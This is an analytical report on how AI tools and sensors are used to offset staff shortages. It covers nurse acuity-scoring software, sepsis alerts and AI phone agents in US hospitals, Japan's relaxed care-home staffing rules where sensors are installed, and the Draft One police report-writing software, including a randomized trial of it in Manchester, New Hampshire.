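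To plan staffing, a hospital has to convert patient acuity into nursing hours. A system used in *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* sorts patients into ten categories, each of which stands for a number of nursing hours per day. The hospital can then compare the hours its patients require with the hours its nurses will work.

Suppose the software estimates that the 24 patients on the invented ward need an average of two nursing hours each during a 12-hour night. That adds up to 48 hours, or four nurses. If the ratings were a quarter lower, the total would be 36 hours, or three nurses. Whether the ward needs a fourth nurse is a matter of judgment, and managers leave that judgment to the software if they simply staff to its number.

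Some of this software rates patients using points that experts set in advance. Wells and Park do not count such scores as AI, but a manager can rely too much on a simple formula as easily as on a complex model. Legal minimum staffing ratios limit the possible harm. California hospitals have had to meet them since 2004, whatever their software recommends, whereas Japan has relaxed its ratios for care homes that install sensors.

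### How well the scores match the work

Womack and colleagues tested Epic's standard rules on six units of an Oregon teaching hospital in 2018. They hid the scores from the nurses and asked them, four hours into each shift, whether their assignment was appropriate. Over 12 weeks, they collected 2,521 pairs of scores and answers. Higher scores went with less favorable answers, as expected, but the correlations were weak, from −0.09 to −0.23. Even in pediatric intensive care, where the correlation was strongest, the score accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how nurses' answers ranked.

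The software may perform better than the test showed. About 95% of the answers were favorable, so there was little dissatisfaction to predict, and nurses may have been reluctant to complain to the colleagues who collected the answers. The researchers concluded that the scores were useful but that someone with clinical judgment had to interpret them.

UCLA Health, the hospital system of the University of California, Los Angeles, reported much better results. In early 2024, its nurses ranked their patients from most to least difficult and reported the software's scores for comparison. *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* reports that about 88% of 1,467 surveys showed no mismatch that needed review, above the hospital's own benchmark of 80%. The nurses could see the scores, so some may have adjusted their rankings to fit. The test also checked only the order of the patients,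 so software that underestimated every patient's needs by 20% would have passed and still left the ward a fifth short of nurses.

Nurses' judgment may be a better guide to staffing than a formula on some wards. *Nurses' Gut Check Beats Hospital Staffing Data at Predicting Falls* (2026) describes research by Eileen Lake and colleagues on more than 1,200 American nursing units. On general medical and surgical units, patients fell less often where nurses considered staffing adequate, but nursing hours per patient had no significant link with falls. In critical care, hours per patient predicted falls better. Womack and colleagues also found their strongest correlations in intensive care. A hospital therefore has more reason to trust a staffing formula in these units than on an ordinary ward, where patients come and go and one nurse may have five or six.

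### The late-charting loop

Union nurses describe a feedback loop in which an overloaded nurse puts off charting, the software counts too little work, and the next shift gets too few nurses, who fall further behind. Nurses report in *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the union's magazine, that the software reads the chart every four to five hours to predict staffing for the next shift. Some evidence supports each step, but its quality varies.

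Short staffing delays nurses' work. In *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs*, Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) studied 2.9 million sets of observations, such as pulse and blood pressure, on 32 wards of an English hospital. About 17% were late enough to count as missed, rising to 44% for the sickest patients. Each extra hour of registered-nurse time per patient per day went with 1.7% fewer missed observations. An extra hour would be a 21% increase over the average of 4.75 hours, but it would cut the share of missed observations only from 17.1% to about 16.8%. The effect on charting could be larger, because a busy nurse may well put off writing notes before skipping a blood-pressure check.

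Late charting can also distort the score. Womack and colleagues name it as one possible reason nurses with similar scores rated their workloads differently. When UCLA nurses investigated the mismatches in their survey, they found late or missing documentation among the causes. UCLA Health's summary does not give the number of such cases or indicate whether the scores were too low.

The evidence that low scores lead to fewer nurses is mostly testimony. Allysha Shin, an intensive care nurse at Keck Medicine of USC in Los Angeles, told Hwang that the hospital cut the hours of the extra nurses who help where needed after it adopted Clairvia, Oracle's acuity software. She said that when nurses objected that several patients might arrive during a shift, managers replied that they would staff only for current demand.

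None of these studies followed a ward through the whole loop, but a simple model indicates how strong the feedback would have to be to double a staffing shortfall. Suppose a ward needs four nurses, but the software always misses 10% of the work, perhaps because it doesn't count teaching patients, and so requests 3.6. If this 10% shortage leaves another 5% of the work uncharted, and later shortages have a proportional effect, the next request is 15% too low and the one after that 17.5% too low. The shortfall levels off at 20%, when the software requests 3.2 nurses.

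If the software always misses a share *u* of the work, and a fraction *k* (less than one) of any shortfall turns into uncharted work, the shortfall settles at *u*/(1 − *k*).

| Extra work uncharted for each 10% shortage of nurses | Final shortfall | Nurses requested when the ward needs four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3.6 |
| 2.5% | 13% | 3.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 3.2 |
| 7.5% | 40% | 2.4 |

The loop would make the error grow without limit only if a shortage caused at least an equal share of the work to go uncharted. The small effects in the English hospital suggest that the loop is weaker than that, but even a moderate loop could double the software's original error. A hospital could estimate *k* by comparing how late nurses chart on short-staffed and fully staffed shifts, since electronic records usually show when a task was done and when it was charted.

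Scoring patients too low also makes a shortage of nurses look smaller. If the software sets the requirement at 3.2 nurses and three turn up, the ward looks almost fully staffed. The US Navy deliberately changed a model's assumptions to reduce its shortage of sailors on paper, and a hospital could understate its own shortage this way without meaning to.

### What nurses report

National Nurses United surveyed its members from January to March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Half said their employer used software to measure patient acuity and predict nursing hours. Of those, 69% said the results did not match their own assessments. About 12% received computer-generated summaries when taking over patients from another nurse. Among nurses whose employers used such summaries, 48% said the summaries did not match their own assessments.

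The survey also asked whether nurses could correct the software. Where hospitals used devices that capture images or sound, 29% of nurses said they could not change the resulting assessments, such as pain scores. Where hospitals used scores to predict complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change them. A nurse who can't change a wrong score may still be able to ignore it, but it stays in the record and may affect decisions made elsewhere.

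The union was campaigning against these systems, and members with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The 69% also does not measure how often the software was wrong. If 12% of patients' scores are mismatched, as at UCLA, a nurse with five patients has about a 47% chance of at least one mismatch on any shift. Most nurses could truthfully report mismatches even if the software rated most patients correctly.

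Newer surveys suggest that AI is spreading through nursing but provide little evidence on how accurate staffing scores are. *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reported in October that 32% of nurses use AI every day, mainly for patient education, communication and administrative work. In a survey described in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026), 65% of hospital nursing professionals said their behavior was tracked. Nurses at the hospital chain HCA have complained that an AI scheduling tool called Timpani ignores their preferences, and have raised concerns about staffing (Twenter, 2026, *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool*).

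### Sepsis alerts

Researchers have studied sepsis alerts much more closely than staffing software. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics early. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a model from Epic that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic record.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed two-thirds of those cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. At those rates, it would flag 180 patients in 1,000 stays, of whom about 23 would develop sepsis, and miss another 47 who would also develop it. If each of the roughly 157 false alarms took 20 minutes to check, staff would spend about 52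 hours on them.

The alerts may also come too late. Hwang quotes a 2023 study which concluded that such a system predicted sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis". This was partly because the model used signs of treatment, such as antibiotic orders, which doctors place because they already suspect an infection.

A poor predictor can still help if people act on it. In a randomized trial with about 600 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland, the hospital showed Epic's alerts to doctors and pharmacists for some patients and hid them for the others. Patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when staff could see the alerts, compared with 3.0 hours when they could not. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The company says the new version performs better, according to Scientific American's *AI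 enters the exam room* (2026). That is plausible, but a model that each hospital trains separately also needs to be tested at each one.

The best results come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues reported on its use in five hospitals, where it flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis before they had received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, after adjustment for differences between patients.

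But the researchers did not assign prompt responses at random. Clinicians may have responded sooner when they were less busy, and patients on less busy wards may have survived more often for other reasons. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the system. If the benefit does depend on a prompt response, a sepsis alert will probably help least on the most understaffed wards. In Acemoglu's terms, the alert complements the labor of nurses and doctors more than it saves labor.

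A prompt response to an alert can also be wrong. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American that a sepsis alert led the charge nurse to order intravenous fluids for an elderly woman with low blood pressure. Hart saw a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. He refused to give the fluids, even after the charge nurse repeated the order. A doctor who overheard the argument prescribed a drug instead. The software only recommended treatment, but the hospital's protocol made the recommendation an instruction. A nurse with several other patients waiting might have had less time to notice the catheter or to argue.

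Hospitals sometimes reject tools that add too little. UC Davis Health, in California, spent about a year testing the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, alongside its existing monitors. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, said that nurses noticed the sickest patients' problems much sooner than the device did. The hospital decided not to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitoring.

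### AI agents that phone patients and sort messages

Newer systems talk to patients directly. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya phones patients before a procedure to open blocked heart arteries, gives them instructions and answers questions. The unit's director told Scientific American that it had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. That is about one nurse's working week each month. Denash Forbes, a nurse at the hospital, testified that nurses must still check Sofiya's work, so the net saving may be smaller.

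The agent, Sofiya, handles mostly routine communication but must sometimes use judgment. A patient who mentions new chest pain while asking about breakfast needs a different response from one who only wants to know when to arrive. The hours saved don't measure how often Sofiya recognizes such a warning. A useful trial would randomly assign patients to calls from the agent or a nurse, then compare complications, canceled procedures and missed warnings.

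Hippocratic AI has offered AI agents for $9 an hour, while registered nurses earn roughly $40, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*. If an agent and a nurse make the same number of calls per hour, the agent saves money as long as a nurse spends less than about 46 minutes checking each hour of its work. At those prices, even a hospital with plenty of nurses would want the agent, and it would have a financial reason to keep the checks short.

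Sorting messages or patients involves more judgment. Hwang reports that Kaiser Permanente, a large California-based health system, uses AI to categorize patients' messages, and that regional staff resolve about a third of them before they reach a doctor. Heather Aguirre, a Kaiser nurse, objected that medical assistants, who are not trained for triage, then decide which of the diverted messages a nurse should see. Kaiser's system is on the filtering rung of the ladder of handover. According to Scientific American, some newer systems can reorder an emergency room's queue with little human input, and a pilot project in Utah uses AI to renew prescriptions.

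Federal officials use the shortage as an argument for such systems. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal Medicare and Medicaid programs, have promoted AI nurses for places without enough doctors and nurses. Kennedy said the Cleveland Clinic had an AI nurse that was indistinguishable from a person and could diagnose as well as any doctor. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Hospital as a Site of Struggle* reports that his claims later proved false.

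Their argument is more reasonable for a remote area than for a large New York hospital. Where the nearest nurse is hours away, the alternative to an AI agent may be nobody. In July 2026, the New York State Nurses Association said that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx had laid off 12 nurses as a direct result of AI (TechSpot, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, 2026). If the union is right, the hospital replaced nurses it already had, which is evidence of cost-cutting rather than scarcity.

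### Laws and union contracts

State laws restrict the titles AI agents may use more than the decisions they may make. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that forbids AI systems to use the title of nurse. Since January 2026, California has barred AI from implying that it holds a health-care license. An earlier California law requires providers to disclose when generative AI writes a message about a patient's care, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. Illinois went further in 2025 and prohibited AI from providing psychotherapy. A phone agent that identifies itself as AI could comply with the laws on titles and disclosure even if nobody has shown that it can recognize an emergency.

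The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has required them since January 2026 to show that their staffing is adequate and that they monitor it, but it does not set a nurse-to-patient ratio. A hospital could rely on acuity scores alone as evidence, which would make errors in the software harder to discover. It could also collect nurses' own assessments, as Lake and colleagues recommend for general wards.

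Some nurses have obtained stricter limits by bargaining. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won protections on AI in their new contract in the fall of 2026, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). Nurses at Keck Medicine were preparing to picket over Clairvia when managers issued a memo saying that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on how many nursing hours patients need. The memo restores the nurses' formal power to overrule the score, but Shin told Hwang that the nurses would have to enforce it themselves. To do that on a busy shift, they need time to argue with a manager, and then someone has to find another nurse.

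## Care homes in Japan: fewer staff allowed where sensors are installed

Japan has changed the law to let some care homes for older people employ fewer workers than the usual minimum if they install bed sensors and other equipment, run a trial and report the results. In the United States, software can reduce the number of nurses on a ward without any change in the law. Japan's health ministry lowered its staffing standard openly, whereas the US Navy cut its crew requirements by quietly adjusting a model.

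### How many care workers Japan needs

Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022. The health ministry currently projects that it will need 2.4 million in fiscal 2026 and 2.72 million in fiscal 2040, or 570,000 more than in 2022. Ministry slides from June 2026 still use these figures. The 570,000 is the difference between future need and the past workforce, so it isn't a forecast of unfilled posts. The projections also depend on local estimates of demand. The previous projection for 2040 was 2.8 million.

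Hiring will get harder because the working-age population is expected to fall from 75.1 million in 2020 to 62.1 million in 2040, according to *第10期介護保険事業計画における手順について* (村中, 2026). About one in 35 people of working age now works in care, and meeting the projected need would require one in 23.

Limited pay contributes to the staff shortage, along with demography. The government sets the fees that care homes receive, which limits what they can pay, and the ministry lists better pay first among its remedies.

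### From 30 workers to 27

Japanese care homes must generally employ at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents who need care, counting part-time staff as fractions of a full-time worker. Since 2024, certain homes have been allowed to employ 0.9 workers for every three residents. For a home with 90 residents, the minimum falls from 30 workers to 27. The option covers mainly private homes and serviced housing licensed to provide care, and excludes *special nursing homes*, which are publicly subsidized and take people with greater needs.

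If each of the 30 workers works 40 hours a week, they provide 1,200 hours, enough to keep about seven people on duty at any time. Losing three workers removes 120 hours a week, or about 11 of the 114 minutes of staff time available per resident per day. The equipment therefore has to save at least that much time to avoid reducing residents' care or making the remaining staff work harder.

Only nine homes, run by three operators, have used the option, according to the ministry's December 2025 briefing to the government's regulatory reform council. Homes of this type already average one worker for every 2.6 residents, or about 35 workers for 90 residents. A 90-resident home with that average staffing could therefore cut five workers under the ordinary rules, without installing sensors or seeking approval.

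The option also could not solve the national shortage. Even if every care service in Japan managed with a tenth fewer workers, the number needed in 2040 would fall by only about 272,000, a little under half of the projected increase.

### The conditions

The ministry relaxed its night-staffing rules first. To earn a bonus for extra night staff, a home normally needed one worker more than the minimum. The ministry reduced this to 0.9 of a worker for homes that had sensors for at least 15% of their residents. In March 2021, it told local governments that special nursing homes of the traditional type could also go below the ordinary night minimum. These homes needed a sensor in every room, and every night worker had to carry a headset or similar device and a phone or tablet that received the alerts. Homes with up to 60 residents always had to have at least one worker present, and larger homes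 at least two.

In 2024, the ministry extended the night rule to geriatric health facilities, which provide rehabilitation, and reduced their minimum from two night workers to 1.6. The rules average night staffing over 16 hours, so a facility can meet this minimum with one worker for the whole period and a second for 9.6 hours, which leaves the first worker alone for more than six hours.

The 0.9 option has the most detailed conditions, which the ministry set out in March 2024. A home must install sensors in every room, give all care workers on a shift a way to talk to each other, and keep its care records electronically. It must also reorganize the work, for example by hiring assistants to make beds and clear tables. A committee that includes front-line staff then oversees a trial of at least three months. During the trial, the home must still roster the usual number of workers, but some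 of them wait in the building and step in only if something goes wrong.

The home has to compare four things before and after the trial.

| Measure | Result required |
|---|---|
| Share of care workers' time spent on direct care | Higher |
| Residents' well-being and everyday functioning | No worse |
| Total working hours and overtime | Shorter |
| Care workers' stress | No worse |

A home that passes notifies its local authority, which then informs the ministry. The home may not go below the staffing level it tested. The committee must keep meeting at least every three months, and the home must repeat the measurements every year.

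The procedure is fairly demanding because it compares each home with the same home at its usual staffing, so doing better than an overloaded night shift is not enough to pass. But the home runs the test itself, and the local authority mainly checks the committee's minutes and asks for the underlying data if it sees a need.

The test of direct care is also easier to pass than it looks, because cutting staff can raise the share of time workers spend on direct care even if residents get no more of it. Suppose each worker spends 240 minutes of an eight-hour shift on direct care. If the home cuts its working staff by a tenth and residents get the same care, each remaining worker has to spend 267 minutes on it, which raises the share of the shift from 50% to 56%.

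A more serious gap is that none of the four tests sets a limit on accidents or near misses, although the committee has to investigate those involving the equipment. A limit would not help much in a single home. A home where falls cause four fractures a year would expect one during a three-month trial, and two would not prove that the risk had risen. The ministry could detect a real increase only by combining results from many homes.

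### Whether to look in at night

On a traditional night shift, a worker walks the corridors at fixed times and looks in on every resident. With sensors, the worker can stay away until a device reports that someone is getting out of bed. Whether the worker opens a particular door at 3 a.m. then depends largely on the sensor, which puts this arrangement on the filtering rung of the ladder of handover.

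Sensors may well be better than staff rounds at catching falls. If rounds are every two hours, a resident who falls at a random moment lies on the floor for an hour on average before anyone comes. A sensor can send an alert within seconds, and it doesn't wake the other residents. Staff in the ministry's pilot homes reported that they could now avoid disturbing residents' sleep, and that night workers who used to patrol several floors had time to write up records.

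A sensor that detects only movement out of bed is much less useful when a resident lies still and struggles to breathe. Some devices also track sleep and vital signs, but the ministry's definition does not require them to. A worker on a round might notice a resident's odd color or a strange sound without looking for either.

The ministry seems aware of this. In its 2021 notice, it forbids a blanket end to regular night rounds and tells homes to decide according to each resident's condition. In a looser 2024 notice, it asks committees only to consider regular rounds for residents at particular risk, but the 2025 briefing still lists individual visits to those who need them as a safety requirement. Staff exercise some of the judgment in advance, when they decide who stays on the list for rounds. If a resident's condition changes after that, the resident depends on the sensor until somebody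 updates the list.

### The pilot studies

The ministry based the 0.9 option partly on pilots in fiscal 2022 and 2023, according to its revised draft of the rule, *第233回介護給付費分科会でのご意見を踏まえた審議報告記載事項の見直し案*. After introducing the option, it studied ten more homes in fiscal 2024. Three had started reorganizing their work the year before, six were new to it, and one was a special nursing home.

The ministry's main result was that workers spent more of each shift on direct care. But each worker also had more residents to look after. Dividing direct-care time by the number of residents per worker shows roughly how the time for each resident changed.

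| Homes | Direct care per eight-hour shift | Residents per worker | Care minutes divided by residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in their second year or later | 209 → 232 minutes | 2.80 → 2.98 | 75 → 78 |
| Six in their first year | 234 → 251 minutes | 2.66 → 2.91 | 88 → 86 |
| One special nursing home | 258 → 277 minutes | 2.70 → 3.00 | 95 → 92 |

By this measure, the care each resident received rose by about 4% in the first group and fell slightly in the other two. The calculation uses plain averages of homes that may differ in size, and in the first group the earlier care times and staffing ratios come from different dates. The result still reflects well on the equipment, because residents got roughly the same care from fewer workers. But the ministry's claim that direct care increased is true mainly of how workers spent their day, rather than of how much care each resident received.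 The count also left out chores that assistants had taken over, which makes direct care look like a larger share of the work.

None of the ten homes cut staffing to the minimum the rule allows. The 0.9 option permits 3.33 residents per worker, and the highest ratio in the study was 3.14. One home ended with slightly more staff per resident than it started with.

In the three experienced homes, slack time fell from 37 minutes per shift to 23. The ministry defines slack time as working time in which staff are free to respond to something unexpected. Workers need it when, for example, two residents call at once.

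The evidence on how residents were affected is weak. The share of staff who thought residents' facial expressions had become livelier rose from 16% to 61% in the experienced homes, but the study was about their own work. There were no comparison homes, and the measures listed in the briefing do not include falls. At the special nursing home, resignations, sick leave and influenza reduced the staff during the study, and managers credited the equipment with keeping care at its earlier level and overtime under control. This was closer to a real shortage than anything the ministry had planned, but only 14 workers took part in the final time survey there.

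### What robots did in other nursing homes

In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, the economists Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka studied a larger number of Japanese homes. They count monitoring sensors as robots, along with machines that lift residents or help them walk. Homes that buy robots may also be richer or better run, which could itself affect staffing, so the economists used regional differences in robot subsidies. If a generous subsidy leads otherwise similar homes to buy more robots, later differences in staffing are probably due to the robots. The method fails if generous regions also helped their care homes in other ways.

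They found that robots increased employment, with more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and made it easier to keep staff. The monthly wages of regular nurses fell. The researchers consider this consistent with a lighter burden of care, though nurses might see it less favorably. In a later version, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) again found better retention and more staff on flexible contracts, but concluded more cautiously that robots "may not be detrimental to workers or quality of care".

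*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) follows homes over time and records which robots they used for which tasks. Homes with robots had more employees and kept them longer, and the link was strongest for monitoring robots. These homes also restrained residents less often, and their residents had fewer pressure ulcers (sores from lying in one position for too long). Restraint use and pressure ulcers are better measures of quality than staff impressions, though good management may partly explain their link with robots. In a research brief on the same study, Lee and colleagues report that robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls.

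These results are encouraging about sensors but offer little support for the 0.9 option. The homes that adopted robots tended to have more workers, and the robots let those workers spend more time on tasks that need a human touch. In Acemoglu's terms, the robots complemented labor. A home that installs the same sensors and then cuts a tenth of its staff cannot assume it will get the same quality. Better retention does ease a shortage, though, and a home can get that benefit without a change in the staffing rules.

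Robots can also create work. The anthropologist James Wright spent months in a Japanese care home that was testing three of them, and described the results in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Care workers gave up on a lifting machine within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. A humanoid robot that led exercises needed a worker beside it to get residents to join in, and staff had to watch how residents treated a robotic seal. Wright studied only one home, and none of the three machines was a bed sensor, which needs far less handling. But somebody has to set up, clean, move and store any machine, and a count of hours saved can easily omit that work.

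### Proposals in 2026

Pressure to relax the rules further has grown. In February 2026, the regulatory reform council listed wider use of the 0.9 option among its action items. The ministry also aims to change staffing ratios in three main types of home by 33.2% between fiscal 2023 and 2040. If that means a third more residents per worker in each type, the homes now eligible for the 0.9 option would go from 2.6 residents per worker to about 3.5, more than the 3.33 that the option allows.

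An advisory council to the finance minister wants faster progress. In November it acknowledged that surveys had found no statistically significant link between care technology and productivity or wages, the welfare newspaper Fukushi Shimbun reported. The council blamed bonus payments that homes lose when they reduce staff, and asked the government to cut those bonuses and loosen their conditions while taking care to maintain quality. Its explanation may be right, but the surveys could also mean that the equipment saves little labor. Smaller bonuses would save public money either way, so it is hard to attribute the proposal to scarcity alone. The council also considers care operators' finances healthy compared with other industries, an argument for lower fees that is hard to reconcile with a shortage of workers.

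The case for relaxing the rules is stronger in the countryside, where some villages may otherwise have no care service at all. In November, the ministry proposed criteria for areas where care services could operate with fewer staff, including places with fewer than five people aged 75 or over per square kilometer, according to 日本時事新聞's *過疎地の介護「特定地域」基準案、75歳以上が1平方キロ5人未満など 市町村が訪問介護を委託する新事業も 厚労省* (2026). The Communist Party's newspaper, Akahata, reported that witnesses had warned an upper house committee in June that looser standards would add to the burden on existing staff.

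The most contested proposal concerns group homes for people with dementia, where residents live in units of up to nine. Each unit now needs its own night worker. On November 26, the ministry proposed letting one worker cover two adjoining units, according to 介護ニュースJoint's *認知症グループホーム、2ユニット1人夜勤を可能に 厚労省提案 安全確保など条件 審議会では反対意見も* (2026). The home would need sprinklers, sensors that alert staff, outside help in an emergency and access to a nurse. Several members of the ministry's advisory committee objected that one person could not cope with two emergencies or take a proper break. The representative of an association of people with dementia and their families opposed the plan, while some other members supported it.

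A simple calculation suggests how much the second worker matters. Suppose 18 residents each need help once during a ten-hour night, at random times, for an average of 15 minutes. One worker is busy 45% of the time, so almost half of all calls come while the worker is with someone else. If two workers share the calls, only about 8% come while both are busy. Sensors would alert a lone worker sooner when a second resident needs help, but they could not give that resident physical help.

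This plan would halve the minimum night staff, whereas the 0.9 option cuts the total by a tenth. Yet 介護ニュースJoint does not list a trial with the second worker on standby among the conditions. Some committee members urged the ministry to run a similar trial, testing the sensors' effect on safety and care while homes keep their present staffing. The ministry has not yet decided.

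## Police reports drafted by AI: adoption ahead of the evidence

An American police department can start using software that drafts its officers' reports without testing it first, whereas a Japanese care home must complete a three-month trial before it can employ fewer workers than the usual minimum. Several departments started using such software before anyone had published a controlled trial of it. The best-known product, Draft One, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into the first draft of a report. Axon, the dominant American supplier of police body cameras, launched it in April 2024.

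### How short of officers the police are

Arietti and Goodison (2026), in *Hiring and Retention of State and Local Law Enforcement Officers, 2020*, counted 64,200 vacant full-time officer posts at the end of 2020, or about 8% of the total. The Bureau of Justice Statistics published this count only in March 2026. A newer survey, IACP's *The State of Recruitment & Retention* (2024), covered 1,158 American agencies, which had on average about 91% of the officers they were authorized to employ.

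Hiring has since improved. PERF (2026), a research organization for police executives, surveyed 197 agencies and found that they hired 17.6% more officers in 2025 than in 2024. Their total staffing was back to its 2022 level but still below its early 2020 level. Resignations had risen by more than 50% between 2019 and 2022, and departments have responded with bonuses, child care and simpler hiring procedures.

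### The staffing argument for Draft One

In August 2024, Axon's founder, Rick Smith, told shareholders that many departments were still 15 to 20% short of officers. He said that if Draft One freed 20 to 25% of an officer's day, it would be almost like adding 20% to the force (KQED, *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing The Reports Police Write*). A quarter of an eight-hour shift is two hours, so an officer who now spends two hours a day on reports would have to stop writing them altogether to save that much. Axon claims more modestly on its website that Draft One halves writing time, which would save this officer one hour.

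Some police chiefs make the same argument. The police department in East Palo Alto, California, had eight vacancies among 36 budgeted posts in 2024, and its chief hoped that Draft One, which cost the city about $40,000 a year, would let officers spend more time on the streets. Stephen Redfearn, the police chief of Boulder, Colorado, told the Justice Department's COPS Office (2025) that AI reporting helps a lot when staffing is down, and added that "this is the best way to present it to your funding source."

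A staffing shortage may help a department justify a budget request for AI report-writing software without being the main reason for the purchase. The assistant chief in Portage, Michigan, said that his department was fully staffed for the first time in 20 years but still used Draft One, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Kennewick, Washington, acquired Axon's AI features when its contract for cameras and Tasers expired, because a new contract would have cost about the same without them. When Proof News reported on its plans in *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*, Kennewick had not turned the features on because it was still deciding which incidents they should cover. Bundling can therefore spread the software to departments that did not set out to buy it.

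Spending on the software can also leave less money for hiring. Smith told investors that understaffed departments were moving money from recruitment to technology. In Pima County, Arizona, the union for sheriff's deputies helped defeat a proposed ten-year, $45 million AI contract, partly because it feared the county would have less money to hire and keep deputies. The contract would have averaged $4.5 million a year, enough to pay for 30 deputies if each costs $150,000 a year.

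### The judgment in a police report

Suppose an officer stops a man near a burgled shop at 2 a.m., searches him and finds a screwdriver. Her report could mention that he was sweating, that he gave his address without hesitation, or that he worked as an electrician. She has to judge which facts matter. She also has to explain why she suspected him before the search, because a court may later decide whether her grounds were sufficient.

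Prosecutors use police reports to decide whether to bring charges, and judges use them when setting bail. Ferguson (2025) adds in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that they influence plea bargains, sentencing and trials. The ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties organization, notes that a police report is often the only official account of an incident. Officers also reread their reports before testifying months or years later.

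A draft made from audio would include the man's answers but omit his sweating, unless the officer had mentioned it aloud. Supporters told the COPS Office that the software also captures speech the officer did not notice or does not remember. That makes the record of the incident more complete, but words the officer never heard cannot have been among her reasons for the search. If she leaves them in her account of those reasons, the report may make the search look better justified than it was.

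Draft One is on the recommending rung of the ladder of handover, since the officer can change or reject its text. It also filters what goes into the report, because an officer who starts from a finished narrative may not think of the facts it leaves out.

### From recording to signature

After an incident, the officer selects a recording and enters the type of crime, its severity and whether anyone was arrested. The software transcribes the audio, and a language model from OpenAI turns the transcript into a narrative without using the video images. The draft contains blanks for missing details, along with comments that the officer has to resolve. Axon can insert deliberate errors to check that someone is reading the draft, and departments can require officers to write a minimum amount themselves.

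Finally, the officer confirms that they have reviewed the text and made any necessary edits, and accepts it as "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". The officer then copies it into the department's records system, and a supervisor reviews the report.

These safeguards depend on the officer noticing mistakes, and some are obvious. In December 2025, an AI program in Heber City, Utah, wrote in a report that an officer had turned into a frog, after his body camera picked up a Disney film playing in the background, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). If the film had been a crime drama, the mistake could have been much more believable and therefore harder to notice.

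Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked experienced officers to correct prewritten reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect had been holding a knife, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. They had no training in editing AI text and knew that no real case depended on their work, so police on duty might do better. According to the same article, Axon's deliberate errors may not be a good test of attention, because they differ from the mistakes AI tends to make. An officer who deletes an absurd sentence could still miss a plausible error elsewhere in the report.

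Nobody can easily check how much of an AI draft an officer changed. In July 2025, EFF, a digital-rights organization, reported that Axon had designed Draft One not to store the first draft, which disappeared when the officer closed the window. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, saw a risk to officers as well as defendants. They warned in a memo published by GeekWire that if an officer testified that AI had introduced an error, no draft would remain to confirm it. In September 2024, they announced that they would not accept reports with AI-written narratives.

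Departments also differ on which cases are suitable for Draft One. When the COPS Office interviewed them, Oklahoma City was using it only for minor incidents without arrests, because some prosecutors wanted to see how it fared in court. Boulder had also started with minor incidents, but extended it to everything, including a sexual assault, after prosecutors praised the quality of the reports. Boulder planned monthly audits to compare reports with the footage. Such audits are a much better test of accuracy than a prosecutor's impression of the writing.

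### The Manchester trial

The police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, was also about 8% short of staff, with 249 of its 271 authorized officers, but it wanted to test Draft One before adopting it fully. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reported the results in the *Journal of Experimental Criminology*.

The researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They registered their methods before collecting the data, so they could not choose a more favorable analysis afterwards. For each of 755 reports, they used the records system to measure the time from when the officer started the report to when the officer submitted it for review.

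They found no significant saving. The table shows several of their analyses, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Reports analyzed | Average time without AI | Estimated effect of AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | 30 minutes faster | 107 minutes faster to 48 slower |
| All 755, on a logarithmic scale | 43 minutes | 2% faster | 20% faster to 20% slower |
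| All but the longest 5% | 47 minutes | 3 minutes slower | 4 minutes faster to 10 slower |
| Those under an hour | 30 minutes | 0.4 minutes slower | 3 minutes faster to 4 slower |

The estimate in the first row is too uncertain to support a conclusion, because a few reports took extremely long to complete. The logarithmic scale reduces the influence of those reports without discarding them. On that scale, the results are compatible with a time saving of up to about 20%, but not with the 50% that Axon advertises. An analysis that compared officers before and after the trial began, using 6,084 reports from a full year, also found no significant effect.

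Besides writing the narrative, officers have to enter details of every person they spoke to and every piece of property they took, and Draft One did not do that for them. Many officers already used templates for common incidents. Barter, a Manchester police lieutenant, thought that checking and correcting the drafts used up much of the time saved on writing.

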